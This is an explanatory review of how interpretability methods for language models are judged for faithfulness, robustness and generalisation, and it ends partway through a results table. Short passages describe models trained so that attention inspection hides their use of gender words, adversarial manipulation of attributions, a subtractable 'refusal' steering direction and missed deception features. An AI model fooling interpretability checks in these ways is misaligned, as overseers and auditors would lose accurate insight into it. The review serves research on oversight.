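# Robustness, generalisability and ethics of interpretability methods for language models

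## Explanation methods for language models and how they are judged

Interpretability is the study of why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it does and what happens inside the model as it produces them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need this kind of study because nobody writes the rules they follow. Developers choose a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers called weights, but no one decides what any single weight is for. Researchers have built many methods that turn the model's computations into something a person can read, such as a highlighted word, a paragraph of reasons or a diagram of components.

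*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker et al., 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a single output, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the model's inner workings. Engineers use both to look for faults, auditors use them to look for bias, and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, popularised the idea of a "right to explanation". An explanation is of little use for these purposes if it is wrong, changes when someone reruns the method, or holds only for the examples on which the method's inventors tried it.

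### From text to activations

To process a text, a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "it" can draw on the vector at "movie". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change from text to text, unlike the model's weights.

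One detail of this design matters for several methods. Each part of a layer adds its result to the vector it received and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write this as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the same vector at the halfway point, once attention has added its share. The activation at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus a sum of contributions. A researcher can take one contribution out, or put a new one in, and let the rest of the computation run.

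The table sets out the kinds of explanation that come up most often.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | One text and the model's output for it | A score for each word or token | These words contributed this much to the output |
| Self-explanation | A prompt that asks the model for reasons or steps | Text by the model itself | These reasons led to the answer |
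| Probe | Activations from many texts, with a label for each | A small classifier and its accuracy | The activations contain this property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a very large body of text | A dictionary of features that people can label | The model represents its input through these concepts |
| Circuit | A behaviour and a set of prompts that bring it out | A subset of the model's components and connections | These parts produce the behaviour |
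| Steering vector | Activations from two contrasting sets of prompts | A direction to add to the activations | A push along this direction changes the behaviour |

### Scores for words

The survey *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) illustrates explanation methods in natural language processing (NLP) with a two-sentence film review: "This movie is great. I love it." A model classifies the review as positive, and an attribution scores each word for its contribution to that result.

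The simplest way to score the word "great" is to remove it, or replace it with "OK", and measure how far the probability of "positive" falls. Gradient methods instead compute how fast the output would change if the vector for "great" moved a very small distance. This takes a single backward pass through the network, whereas removal takes a new run for every word. The change is somewhat artificial, however, because there is usually no actual word that close to "great".

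LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's output from the words still present. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, and the fitted weights are the scores. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine the words joining the text one at a time. The score of a word is the change it makes on joining, averaged over every possible order:

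φ(word) = average over all orders of [ f(earlier words + word) − f(earlier words) ]

where f is the model's output on a partial text.

These definitions can disagree even when each is applied correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". By removal, "good" scores 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 in the full phrase. By SHAP, "good" adds 0.4 if it joins first and subtracts 0.3 if it joins after "not", so its score is the average, +0.05. The two scores have opposite signs because a word's contribution can reasonably be defined in more than one way. A twenty-word text has over a million subsets of words, so programs that compute LIME or SHAP scores usually take a random sample, and the result then also depends on the random seed and the sample size.

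Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain. For every position, each attention unit, or head, computes a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much it draws from each other position. A large weight shows where one head took information from, but not necessarily how important that information is, because a large model has many heads in many layers, each of which further processes the information it takes. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that studies of whether attention provides explanations have reached conflicting conclusions.

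Madsen and colleagues also sort methods by how much access they need. SHAP needs only the model's outputs, gradients need access to the network itself, and attention weights exist only in models that use attention. A customer who uses a model through a web page can therefore do little more than remove words from the input and ask questions. The results of all these methods concern which inputs mattered, not how the model used them.

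### Reasons in the model's own words

A self-explanation is easier to get than any score, because one only has to ask the model for it. Most readers also find self-explanations far easier to follow than attributions. They can refer to abstract ideas ("the reviewer sounds enthusiastic"), whereas an attribution can only highlight words. Madsen and colleagues see a trade-off in which explanations may reflect the model's behaviour less closely as they become more abstract and easier to understand.

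The trade-off arises from how language models generate text. When asked why it classified a review as positive, a model produces its explanation as it produces any other text, one probable token after another, so the explanation need not match the computation that led to the classification. Reasoning steps written before the answer, often called chain of thought, are more closely tied to the answer. The model computes its answer from all the preceding tokens, including these steps, so the steps can shape it. But they may have little effect, or the answer may also depend on influences that never appear in the text.

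### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier used to test whether a layer of a model holds information about a property such as grammatical tense. To test for tense, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, stores the activations at that layer, labels each sentence as past or present, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned in training, and g converts the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new sentences, information about tense can be read from that layer's activations.

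A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and others in which models encoded tense and number although neither was relevant to the task. A probe can also succeed by memorising labels. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones, a method Barez and colleagues recommend. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 93% on random ones, its high score mostly reflects its own capacity to memorise.

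A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. The motive for it is that a single unit in the network, a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so that a neuron-by-neuron reading of the model is confusing. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. In its standard form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

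‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h)

E is the part that writes the list z, and D is the part that rebuilds the activation from it. The first term penalises poor rebuilding and the second penalises lists with many or large entries. The number λ sets the balance between them, and somebody has to choose it. (Some versions drop λ and keep only the k largest entries, in which case somebody has to choose k.)

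Each place in the list is a feature, which at this stage has a number but no name. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes one procedure for naming it, in which a language model receives the ten passages on which the feature is most active, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and writes a short description of what they have in common. The resulting explanation depends on two claims: that the feature is a unit with which the model really computes, and that the label fits it. Either claim can be false while the other is true; for example, a label can fit a feature that the model never uses.

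### Circuits and steering vectors

A circuit is a proposed explanation of how parts of a model work together. The standard small example is the circuit that continues a repeated sequence, such as predicting "C" after "A B C A B". In a two-layer model built only from attention, this circuit consists of two connected attention heads. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "C" carries information about "B". The second head, working at the final "B", uses this information to find the position of "C" and raises the probability of "C" as the next token. Some researchers look for circuits that explain a capability across a set of prompts, while others trace the computation for a single prompt. In both cases, the circuit is found using particular prompts and is not guaranteed to apply to others.

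A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. For example, subtracting the average on prompts the model answers from the average on comparable prompts it refuses gives a candidate "refusal" direction, v. Adding a multiple of v to the activation h during use, h̃ = h + αv, should make refusals more common, and subtracting it should make them rarer. The claim that this works often comes with a stronger one, that v is how the model represents refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring the second claim from the first, since the intervention may disturb several features at once or work through an unintended mechanism.

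### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person.

Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that faithfulness and plausibility do not guarantee each other. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless. One could also ask people which words they would rely on to judge a film review and present their answers as an explanation of the model. Readers would find this explanation entirely convincing, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

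In a less contrived case, Pruthi and others trained a model to put almost no attention on "he" and "she" while still using those words for its predictions. Someone who inspected the attention weights would have seen a model that appeared to ignore gender, and might have approved it for use. An explanation that looks odd at least makes people suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome when an explanation has legal consequences.

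An odd explanation proves little by itself. If an attribution gives its highest scores to "the" and "a", the method may have failed, or the model may really depend on those words because of a quirk in its training data, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone. That is a good reason not to select methods by how sensible their output seems, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. A system built to convince users succeeds whenever they agree with it, even when it is wrong, so its goal differs from theirs.

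### Testing without an answer key

Researchers usually cannot measure faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the correct one, because they do not have the correct one. If they already knew why the model gave its output, they would not need the explanation. Human judges cannot supply the correct explanation either, because they know how they would have decided themselves but cannot see how the model did. The model's owner has all of its weights, but inspecting them does not show which short account of them is true.

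Researchers can construct datasets for which they know what a faithful explanation must show. In one procedure that Lyu and colleagues describe, they randomly reassign the labels of a set of film reviews, then change every article to "the" in the reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. Any model that beats chance on these reviews must be using the articles, so a faithful attribution has to point to them. An attribution method that misses them has failed, but finding them is only limited evidence that a method is faithful, since a planted cue is much simpler than whatever models pick up from ordinary text.

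Researchers usually judge explanations of ordinary models and tasks with a deletion test. They remove what the explanation identifies, run the model again, and check whether the output changes. Two measures are common for explanations that identify words.

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the named words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(named words alone)

Here p is the probability the model gives to its original answer. As an invented example, suppose p is 0.95 for the full review and the explanation consists of the words "great" and "love". If p is 0.55 when those words are removed and 0.93 when only they are kept, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores count in the explanation's favour.

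To delete a component inside a model, researchers replace its activations with reference values, such as an average over other inputs. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if the behaviour degrades without it, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on reference values. They advise comparing the circuit with random sets of components of the same size, and say that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Amnesic probing applies deletion to probes by subtracting from an activation h the part along the probe's direction w, so that h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, and measuring whether the model gets worse at its task.

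The first weakness that all of these tests share is that deletion produces unnatural inputs. Nobody writes a review like "This movie is. I it.", and the model may do badly on it because the text is strange rather than because two informative words are missing. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to build a system and the inputs it receives in use. Hooker and others tried to avoid the problem with image classifiers by also removing the supposedly important features from the training data and retraining, but the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining.

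Redundancy causes a different error. If "great" and "love" would each be enough for a positive verdict, deleting either one does not change the verdict, and the test suggests that neither word mattered. Models also have internal redundancy, so even when an amnesic probe leaves performance unchanged, the model may still have used the removed information.

Lyu and colleagues consider circularity the most fundamental objection, because a deletion test uses one attribution method, removal, to judge the others. In the "not good" example, SHAP gave "good" a score of +0.05. A deletion test would mark that as an error because removal gives −0.3, even though SHAP had computed its score exactly as defined. A good result on a deletion test therefore means, in part, that a method resembles removal.

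Other checks avoid this circularity. One is to scramble the model's weights and run the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, the method was not explaining the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Another check tests whether a person or a second model predicts the first model's outputs better with the explanation than without it. However, the explanation may help only because it leaks the output. For example, if the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" in an explanation may reveal the verdict without teaching the reader anything about the model. Passing several such tests raises confidence but does not prove that an explanation is faithful, so Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

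### Robustness and generalisability

An explanation is robust, or stable, if it stays the same when something changes that should not matter. A claim of robustness must specify what changes, which is usually the wording of the input, the random seed, or a minor setting such as λ or the number of samples. If only the explanation method's seed changes, the model and the text are the same, so any difference between the explanations comes from the method. But the model may process a reworded prompt differently, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues advise against using robustness to measure faithfulness, even when the model's output stays the same, though they accept that stable explanations are easier for people to understand.

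Another test varies the random seed used to train the model itself. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares equivalent models that differ only in the randomness of their training. Each model yields a list of word scores for the same text. The study correlates each list with the average of the others, then averages the correlations. A value near 1 means that the models' explanations agree.

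When explanations are short lists, a common way to compare them is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose one run on the film review gives "great", "love", "movie", "this" and "it" as its top five words, and another gives "great", "love", "movie", "is" and "I". The lists share three of seven distinct words, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. For longer lists, the score can seem low given how many items the lists share. Two top-20 lists that share 14 items have an overlap of 0.54 (14/26), and two that share 10 have an overlap of only 0.33 (10/30).

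The same score can mean different things in different texts. The review has only seven distinct words, so any two top-five lists from it must share at least three, and the lowest possible score is 0.43. In a document of 200 distinct words, two random top-five lists would usually share nothing, so 0.43 would be well above chance. The measure also ignores the order of the items. SAE features from two training runs have no names in common, so a researcher has to pair them by similarity before counting how many the runs share.

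Generalisability concerns whether a method still works, or a finding still holds, after changes that do matter, such as a new task, set of prompts, model or language. For example, LIME may or may not be as faithful on legal documents as on film reviews, and a circuit found in one model may or may not appear in another. Whether a finding generalises can depend on how specific it is. The claim that models continue repeated sequences with a pair of cooperating heads may hold widely, but the claim that a certain numbered head does the matching holds for one model only. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which claims should generalise.

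A method can have one of these properties without the others. A method that always names the first five words of the text has an overlap of 1 across seeds in every task and language, but it is nearly always wrong. A method that scores words by looking them up in a list of positive and negative terms would be just as stable. It might be right about film reviews, where models plausibly rely on such words, but it would be useless for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Conversely, an unstable method can be right. If "great" and "love" are each enough to produce the model's prediction, a method that names "great" on one run and "love" on the next has an overlap of zero, even though both explanations are correct.

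### What counts as an ethical question

The ethical questions concern how explanations affect people. Some people receive explanations and act on them, like a doctor who sees certain words highlighted in a patient's notes, or a loan applicant who is given a reason for a refusal. Others are described by explanations that somebody else reads, like a job applicant whose rejection a model justifies to a recruiter. An explanation can also expose people who never asked for one, for instance when a probe recovers a personal attribute that their text did not mention. Unstable or incorrect explanations become an ethical problem when they affect someone in one of these positions. They can affect many people at once, because explanations also serve as a safeguard. Madsen and colleagues point out that no list of protected attributes is likely to be complete, so people, such as an ethics review committee,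 must do part of a model's ethical assessment by inspecting its explanations. If those explanations are unfaithful, the committee may approve a model it would otherwise have stopped.

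## What surveys of interpretability say is missing

Madsen and colleagues reported in 2021 that studies of attention disagreed, and Lyu and colleagues objected in 2022 that deletion tests are circular. Both points raise doubts about faithfulness. Later surveys also claim that results change for no good reason, that nobody knows how far they generalise to new models and inputs, and that few researchers test explanations on people. These criticisms often appear together, but they rest on different evidence, and some have very little.

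### Robustness

Barez and colleagues argue that many techniques for studying model internals require researchers to choose many settings, and that the results vary with factors that look irrelevant. Papers often don't address reproducibility, and the field does not yet treat improving it as a goal. Their survey therefore makes stability one of five standards for such work, along with faithful attribution, completeness, causal validity and usefulness to people. They recommend that researchers rerun a method with several random seeds, other settings and reworded inputs, and report the fragile findings as well as those that held up. They concede that meeting all five standards may take too many resources in a large study, and that there is no theoretical basis for setting a passing score.

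One source of the trouble is that the settings often have no stated meaning. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give LIME as an example in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A researcher using LIME must decide how closely an altered copy of the text has to resemble the original to count in the fit, but LIME's definition does not specify which aspect of the explanation this choice should control. The sparsity setting of an SAE has the same problem. This makes robustness hard to define. If the researcher lets more heavily altered copies count, LIME describes the model's behaviour over a wider range of texts, so the scores may change because they correctly answer a slightly different question.

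Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers too often present a hypothesis about a component as a conclusion. In one of their examples, Bolukbasi and others showed people the texts that most strongly activated a given direction inside BERT, an early transformer language model, and asked what the texts had in common. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from, although the model and the direction were the same.

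Explanations can also change when researchers look more closely. In 2023 Chughtai and others proposed an account of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A year later Stander and others argued that the account was incomplete and offered a different one. Wu and others then found both incomplete and proposed a framework that covers the two. Barez and colleagues conclude from this that even rigorous reverse engineering yields only the best explanation so far. That seems right, though this case looks more like ordinary scientific progress than like a method that gives random results. It is mostly a reason to be cautious about certifying a model based on the first account of how it works.

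Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies that use a harsher test, in which an adversary trains a model, or slightly alters an input, so that an attribution method highlights whatever the adversary chooses. Freiesleben and König reply that such cases are very unlike the problems for which people use these methods. This reply works for a developer debugging her own model, but it is much weaker for an auditor, because the company under audit may have a reason to mislead her.

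### Generalisation

Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of mechanistic research had dealt with three model families: convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. They called it a somewhat open question how far the findings extend beyond these families. They also distinguished between whether methods transfer and whether conclusions do, since a technique for finding circuits may work on a new architecture but find a completely different circuit there. They cited some success in transferring methods, including from transformers to state-space models, which process text by updating a running summary instead of using attention. They had less to report on conclusions, because a field that studies mostly transformers can't easily tell whether a finding applies to transformers in general or only to one model.

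Barez and colleagues go further and say that current approaches "struggle to generalise under distribution shift". This implies that researchers have tested generalisation and found it poor, whereas a lack of comparisons would leave the question open. For steering vectors, the survey cites work by Tan and others in which vectors built from one dataset often did worse on related tasks. It also cites a study by Heindrich and others that found degradation, and more encouraging results from Agarwal and others in 2025.

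The survey's discussion of deployment is more tentative about other methods. SAE features "may" respond unreliably to inputs unlike their training data, and circuits that researchers checked on curated examples "may" compute something different on other examples of the same behaviour. Both concerns are reasonable, but the passage gives no measurements to support them. In the discussion of deployment failures, the general verdict on "current approaches" therefore rests mostly on evidence about steering vectors.

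A steering vector can stop working without producing an error message. One that reduces toxic language on a benchmark might do nothing about new slang or insults in another language. An operator would have to keep testing the model's behaviour to notice such failures.

The mixture-of-experts layers in many current language models add a further difficulty. In these layers, a router sends each activation to a few small MLPs, called experts, from a set of 8 to 256 or more. If a researcher replaces an activation at one of these layers to see what it does, later layers may select different experts, and the researcher cannot easily separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the new routing. The usual test for a circuit is therefore less conclusive in these models than in the older ones for which researchers developed it.

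### What 617 papers claim to do

Surveys usually support their complaints with examples, which can be found for any complaint, but Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to count instead. They collected papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Their paper gives the period as 2023–2024, although its table of results also includes ICLR 2025. They searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each paper was mainly about explaining models. Gemini then answered twenty yes-or-no questions about the 617 papers that remained.

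To check whether the pattern was specific to those conferences, they asked the same questions about related papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The ACL figures are more relevant to language models, since only 26% of the papers in the main audit demonstrated an application to text, while 46% demonstrated one to images.

| What the paper claims | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | ACL 2025 |
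|---|---|---|
| Its main contribution is a new method | 77% | 66% |
| It formally defines interpretability or explainability | 11% | 4% |
| It tests the faithfulness of explanations | 56% | 55% |
| It proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% | 20% |
| It includes a user study | 11% | 20% |
| It is mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 27% |

These figures count claims. Gemini was deliberately not asked to judge whether a faithfulness test was any good, so the 56% is compatible with a field that tests faithfulness well and with one in which half the papers run only a weak deletion test.

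The check on Gemini's accuracy compared its answers with answers made by hand for only 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question. They agreed on 22 (88%). With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. There was also little more than one check per question, so nobody knows how accurate any single row of the table is.

The low percentages are the most sensitive to Gemini's errors. If Gemini gave the wrong answer 12% of the time regardless of the truth, it would report user studies in 12% of papers even if no paper contained one. Its errors are probably not spread so evenly, and it may equally have missed some studies. But even if it missed half of all the user studies, they would still appear in only about a fifth of the papers.

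Another problem is that the 77% figure covers a much broader field than the methods Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise. They criticise post-hoc methods, which explain a model after its training, and exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Yet only a quarter of the 617 papers claimed to be mainly about post-hoc explanations of black-box models, while half claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction.

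None of the audit's twenty questions covers whether a paper reran its method with another seed or tried it on a second model or dataset. The audit is good evidence that researchers prefer inventing methods to defining what the methods are for. It is only indirect evidence about robustness and generalisation, because a field that seldom defines its goals probably also seldom checks them under varied conditions.

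### What practitioners check

The same authors surveyed people who use these methods. They received 43 responses and based their main results on 34 of them, leaving out nine people who had worked only with models interpretable by design. About 71% of the 34 were academics and 18% worked in industry. Each described a recent project, and most questions allowed more than one answer.

Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated correctness. Five of those eight expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what they already believed, and the other three were not sure. Only twelve respondents had used a quantitative metric, and four had run a user study.

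The five people who relied on their expectations judged their explanations by plausibility, the standard Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. The most common check, used by fifteen people, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge. This has a similar weakness, because experts cannot see how the model reached its output.

People had also chosen their methods in ways that make inconsistent results likely. Feature attribution was the most popular class, and its 24 users named 16 different techniques. Of the 34, 18 had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only 10 cited rigorous research behind it. About a quarter said it was unclear how to set the method's parameters.

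Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped, 15 of them significantly and 11 moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues give two reasons for caution: people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and earlier work by Kaur and others found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. But the respondents' satisfaction may be justified in some uses. Someone who uses SHAP to find a mislabelled column in a dataset can confirm the error by looking at the column, so it hardly matters whether the scores were faithful, but it does matter when someone shows the scores to a patient.

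The survey had only 34 respondents, too few to show how common any of this is. Even with a random sample of that size, the figure of 44.1% would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. Only four respondents had used mechanistic methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues also claim that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. That may be true, but the published questions did not ask people why they had not used a metric.

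### Whether theory can wait

An obvious objection is that in machine learning, methods have usually come before theory. Engineers built deep networks that recognised images and translated text long before anyone had a good theory of why they worked, and that theory is still unfinished. On this view, researchers should keep inventing explanation methods and settle the definitions later.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning could do without theory because it had a clear measure of success. Predictions became more accurate and benchmarks converged, so everyone could see which ideas to keep. Explanation research has no comparable measure, so they think more methods will probably add to the confusion. They also reject the argument that it is too early for foundations while many existing methods are broken. The foundations they want are agreed goals and tests that a future method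 could fail, not theorems about LIME. When others argue that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now, they reply that the field will waste effort on dead ends, but they don't ask anyone to stop developing methods in the meantime.

The argument's weak point is its claim that there is no signal. Barez and colleagues list several recent benchmarks for mechanistic methods, including MIB, which scores circuits, and AxBench, which scores how well a method steers a model towards a given concept. On AxBench, simple baselines clearly steered models better than SAEs did, a result that Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves cite. So at least some claims about explanation methods can already fail in a fair comparison, even without an agreed definition of an explanation.

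However, a benchmark like this measures control, and a feature that steers badly might still describe the model correctly. SAEs, circuits and steering vectors also have different scores for different purposes, and there is no common scale for comparing them. The objection therefore holds for narrow engineering tasks, where researchers can keep trying methods and use the ones that work. It is much weaker when applied to the claim that a given explanation is the reason for a given output, which is the claim that matters to an applicant or an auditor.

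### Whether the field neglects ethics

The audit cannot show whether explanation researchers neglect ethics, because none of its questions covers the subject. Its closest measure was a count of user studies, but a user study may test only whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour, and a paper can discuss privacy at length without running one. The main audit also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where studies with people are more common. Among the 34 practitioners, twenty gave enhancing trust as a goal of their explanations, which is a good goal only if the model deserves the trust, and three gave compliance with regulations.

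Ethical points also appear under other names. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the model to decide otherwise. Such an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still show that a different age or race would have changed the outcome. They treat this as a problem of usefulness, since nobody can act on it. The explanation may also be evidence of discrimination, but a search for "ethics" would miss this discussion.

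In mechanistic interpretability, the charge of neglect is now out of date in one respect. Barez and colleagues devote a long discussion to the risks of the field's own methods, which they divide into four classes:

- **Epistemic risk** is false confidence from an incomplete or unfaithful analysis.
- **Operational risk** is the silent failure of a tool after deployment.
- **Adversarial risk** is the use of published methods or findings to attack a model.
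- **Opportunity cost** is the loss of other safety work that the same money and effort could have supported.

The survey describes false confidence as perhaps the most insidious problem. In one of its hypothetical cases, a safety team retrains a model and then inspects the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that contributes to deception and declares the model safer, but it never examined features with harmless-looking labels, which can also influence deception. The survey recommends stating exactly what was covered so that readers can weigh the claim, as in "No deception circuit was found among the top 10% of components by attribution score". Current methods cannot support the broader claim that "no deception circuit exists".

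This is an ethical matter even though the survey classifies it under knowledge, because people outside the team bear the consequences if the team is wrong. However, all four classes concern whether a model is safe and whether its developers are right to think so. None of them covers privacy, such as the risk that probing a model could expose someone's data, or the possibility that explanations serve some groups of people worse than others. Elsewhere, the survey treats bias as something to find in a model, as in its example of an automated agent probing for a gender bias that the model conceals.

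Sharkey and colleagues focus on institutions, noting that companies do much of the research, publish selectively, and often have a financial interest in the results. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call this false and describe it as lobbying against regulation. They also report Krishnan's argument that people who want fairness or safety often assume they need interpretability, and so mistake one possible solution for the problem. A bank that wants to know whether it treats men and women equally might learn more by comparing its decisions than by studying its model's internals.

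Some of these questions are philosophical, as the surveys increasingly acknowledge. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that researchers turn to philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for help in deciding what counts as an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues think the aim of "understanding" a model for its own sake deserves philosophical scrutiny. They cite Smart and Kasirzadeh's argument that nobody can identify fairness inside a model without knowing the setting in which people use it. The same data can look fair under one definition of fairness and unfair under another.

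Barez and colleagues ask whether several explanations of one behaviour can all be valid, given that a researcher may describe the same circuit at different levels of detail. The choice among these explanations may be a harmless matter of wording for a scientist, but it determines which reasons a rejected loan applicant sees and whether she can contest them.

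## Whether word-importance explanations are stable

Attribution methods can disagree even when nobody retrains the model, rewords the text or reruns the method. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.8 for "not bad". Removal and the Shapley value (a word's average effect over all orders of adding the words, which SHAP estimates) give the two words of "not bad" different scores.

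| Word | Removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | average of −0.1 and 0.7 = 0.3 |
| bad | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | average of −0.4 and 0.4 = 0 |

Both columns are correct. Removing "bad" leaves only "not" and lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, so the removal method gives "bad" a high score. Shapley values divide the change from the empty text to the full text, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, among the words. "Bad" lowers the output by 0.4 when it comes first and raises it by 0.4 when it follows "not", so its Shapley value is zero. The removal scores add up to 1.1, far more than the 0.3 rise, because the combined effect of the two words counts towards both scores.

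Readers will think that "bad" helped make the review positive if they see the removal scores, but they may think that the model ignored the word if they see the Shapley values.

### Disagreement between methods

Such conflicts also occur in practice. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) cite work by Jain and Wallace and by Krishna and others that found great disagreement between supposedly faithful attribution methods. They also cite a "no free lunch" theorem by Han and others, which treats each method as a simple approximation to the model over some set of altered inputs and shows that no single method is best over every such set. Companies use these methods to explain insurance and loan assessments, so the reason a customer is given can depend on which method the company uses.

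People sometimes disagree about whether a method is wrong because they disagree about what it should measure. For example, suppose one microphone records a speaker with traffic in the background, and another records only the traffic. A model can recover the speech by subtracting the second recording from the first. The traffic recording contains no information about what the speaker said, but the model needs it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such an input a suppressor variable and lists proofs that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give suppressor variables some importance. (Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a row of blank tokens, to the actual text.) This is a defect if the user wants to know which inputs carry information about the right answer, but it is correct if she wants to know which inputs the model used.

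In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and others proved a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if adding two models' outputs to make a new model also adds their scores. For moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, using these scores to infer how a model behaves can be no better than random guessing.

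A second model could ignore "bad" completely, giving 0.5 for the empty text and for "bad", and 0.8 for "not" and for "not bad". Its Shapley values would be 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the same as the first model's. The Shapley values therefore can't distinguish the two models, even though deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the first model's output from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves the second's at 0.8.

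The theorems show what can happen within a class of models, but not how often it happens in the models people train. Drawing on these results, Bilodeau and others recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. If the question is whether the verdict would stay the same without "bad", running the model once on "not" is enough.

### Retraining with another seed

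Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in a random seed. Both classifiers in a pair started from the same pretrained encoder, a transformer that turns text into vectors but does not write text. The seed therefore set only the starting weights of the layers above the encoder, which convert the vectors into a label. They used four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four kinds of text (financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and biographies).

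The two classifiers agreed on the vast majority of texts, and Zafar and colleagues compared explanations only for those texts. For each text, they took the quarter of tokens that scored highest for each classifier and computed the Jaccard overlap between the two sets. They then compared one of the trained classifiers with an untrained one, which they made by giving the layers above the encoder new random weights. The table gives averages over the sixteen combinations of encoder and dataset. SmoothGrad, one of the methods in the table, averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input.

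| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between a trained and an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

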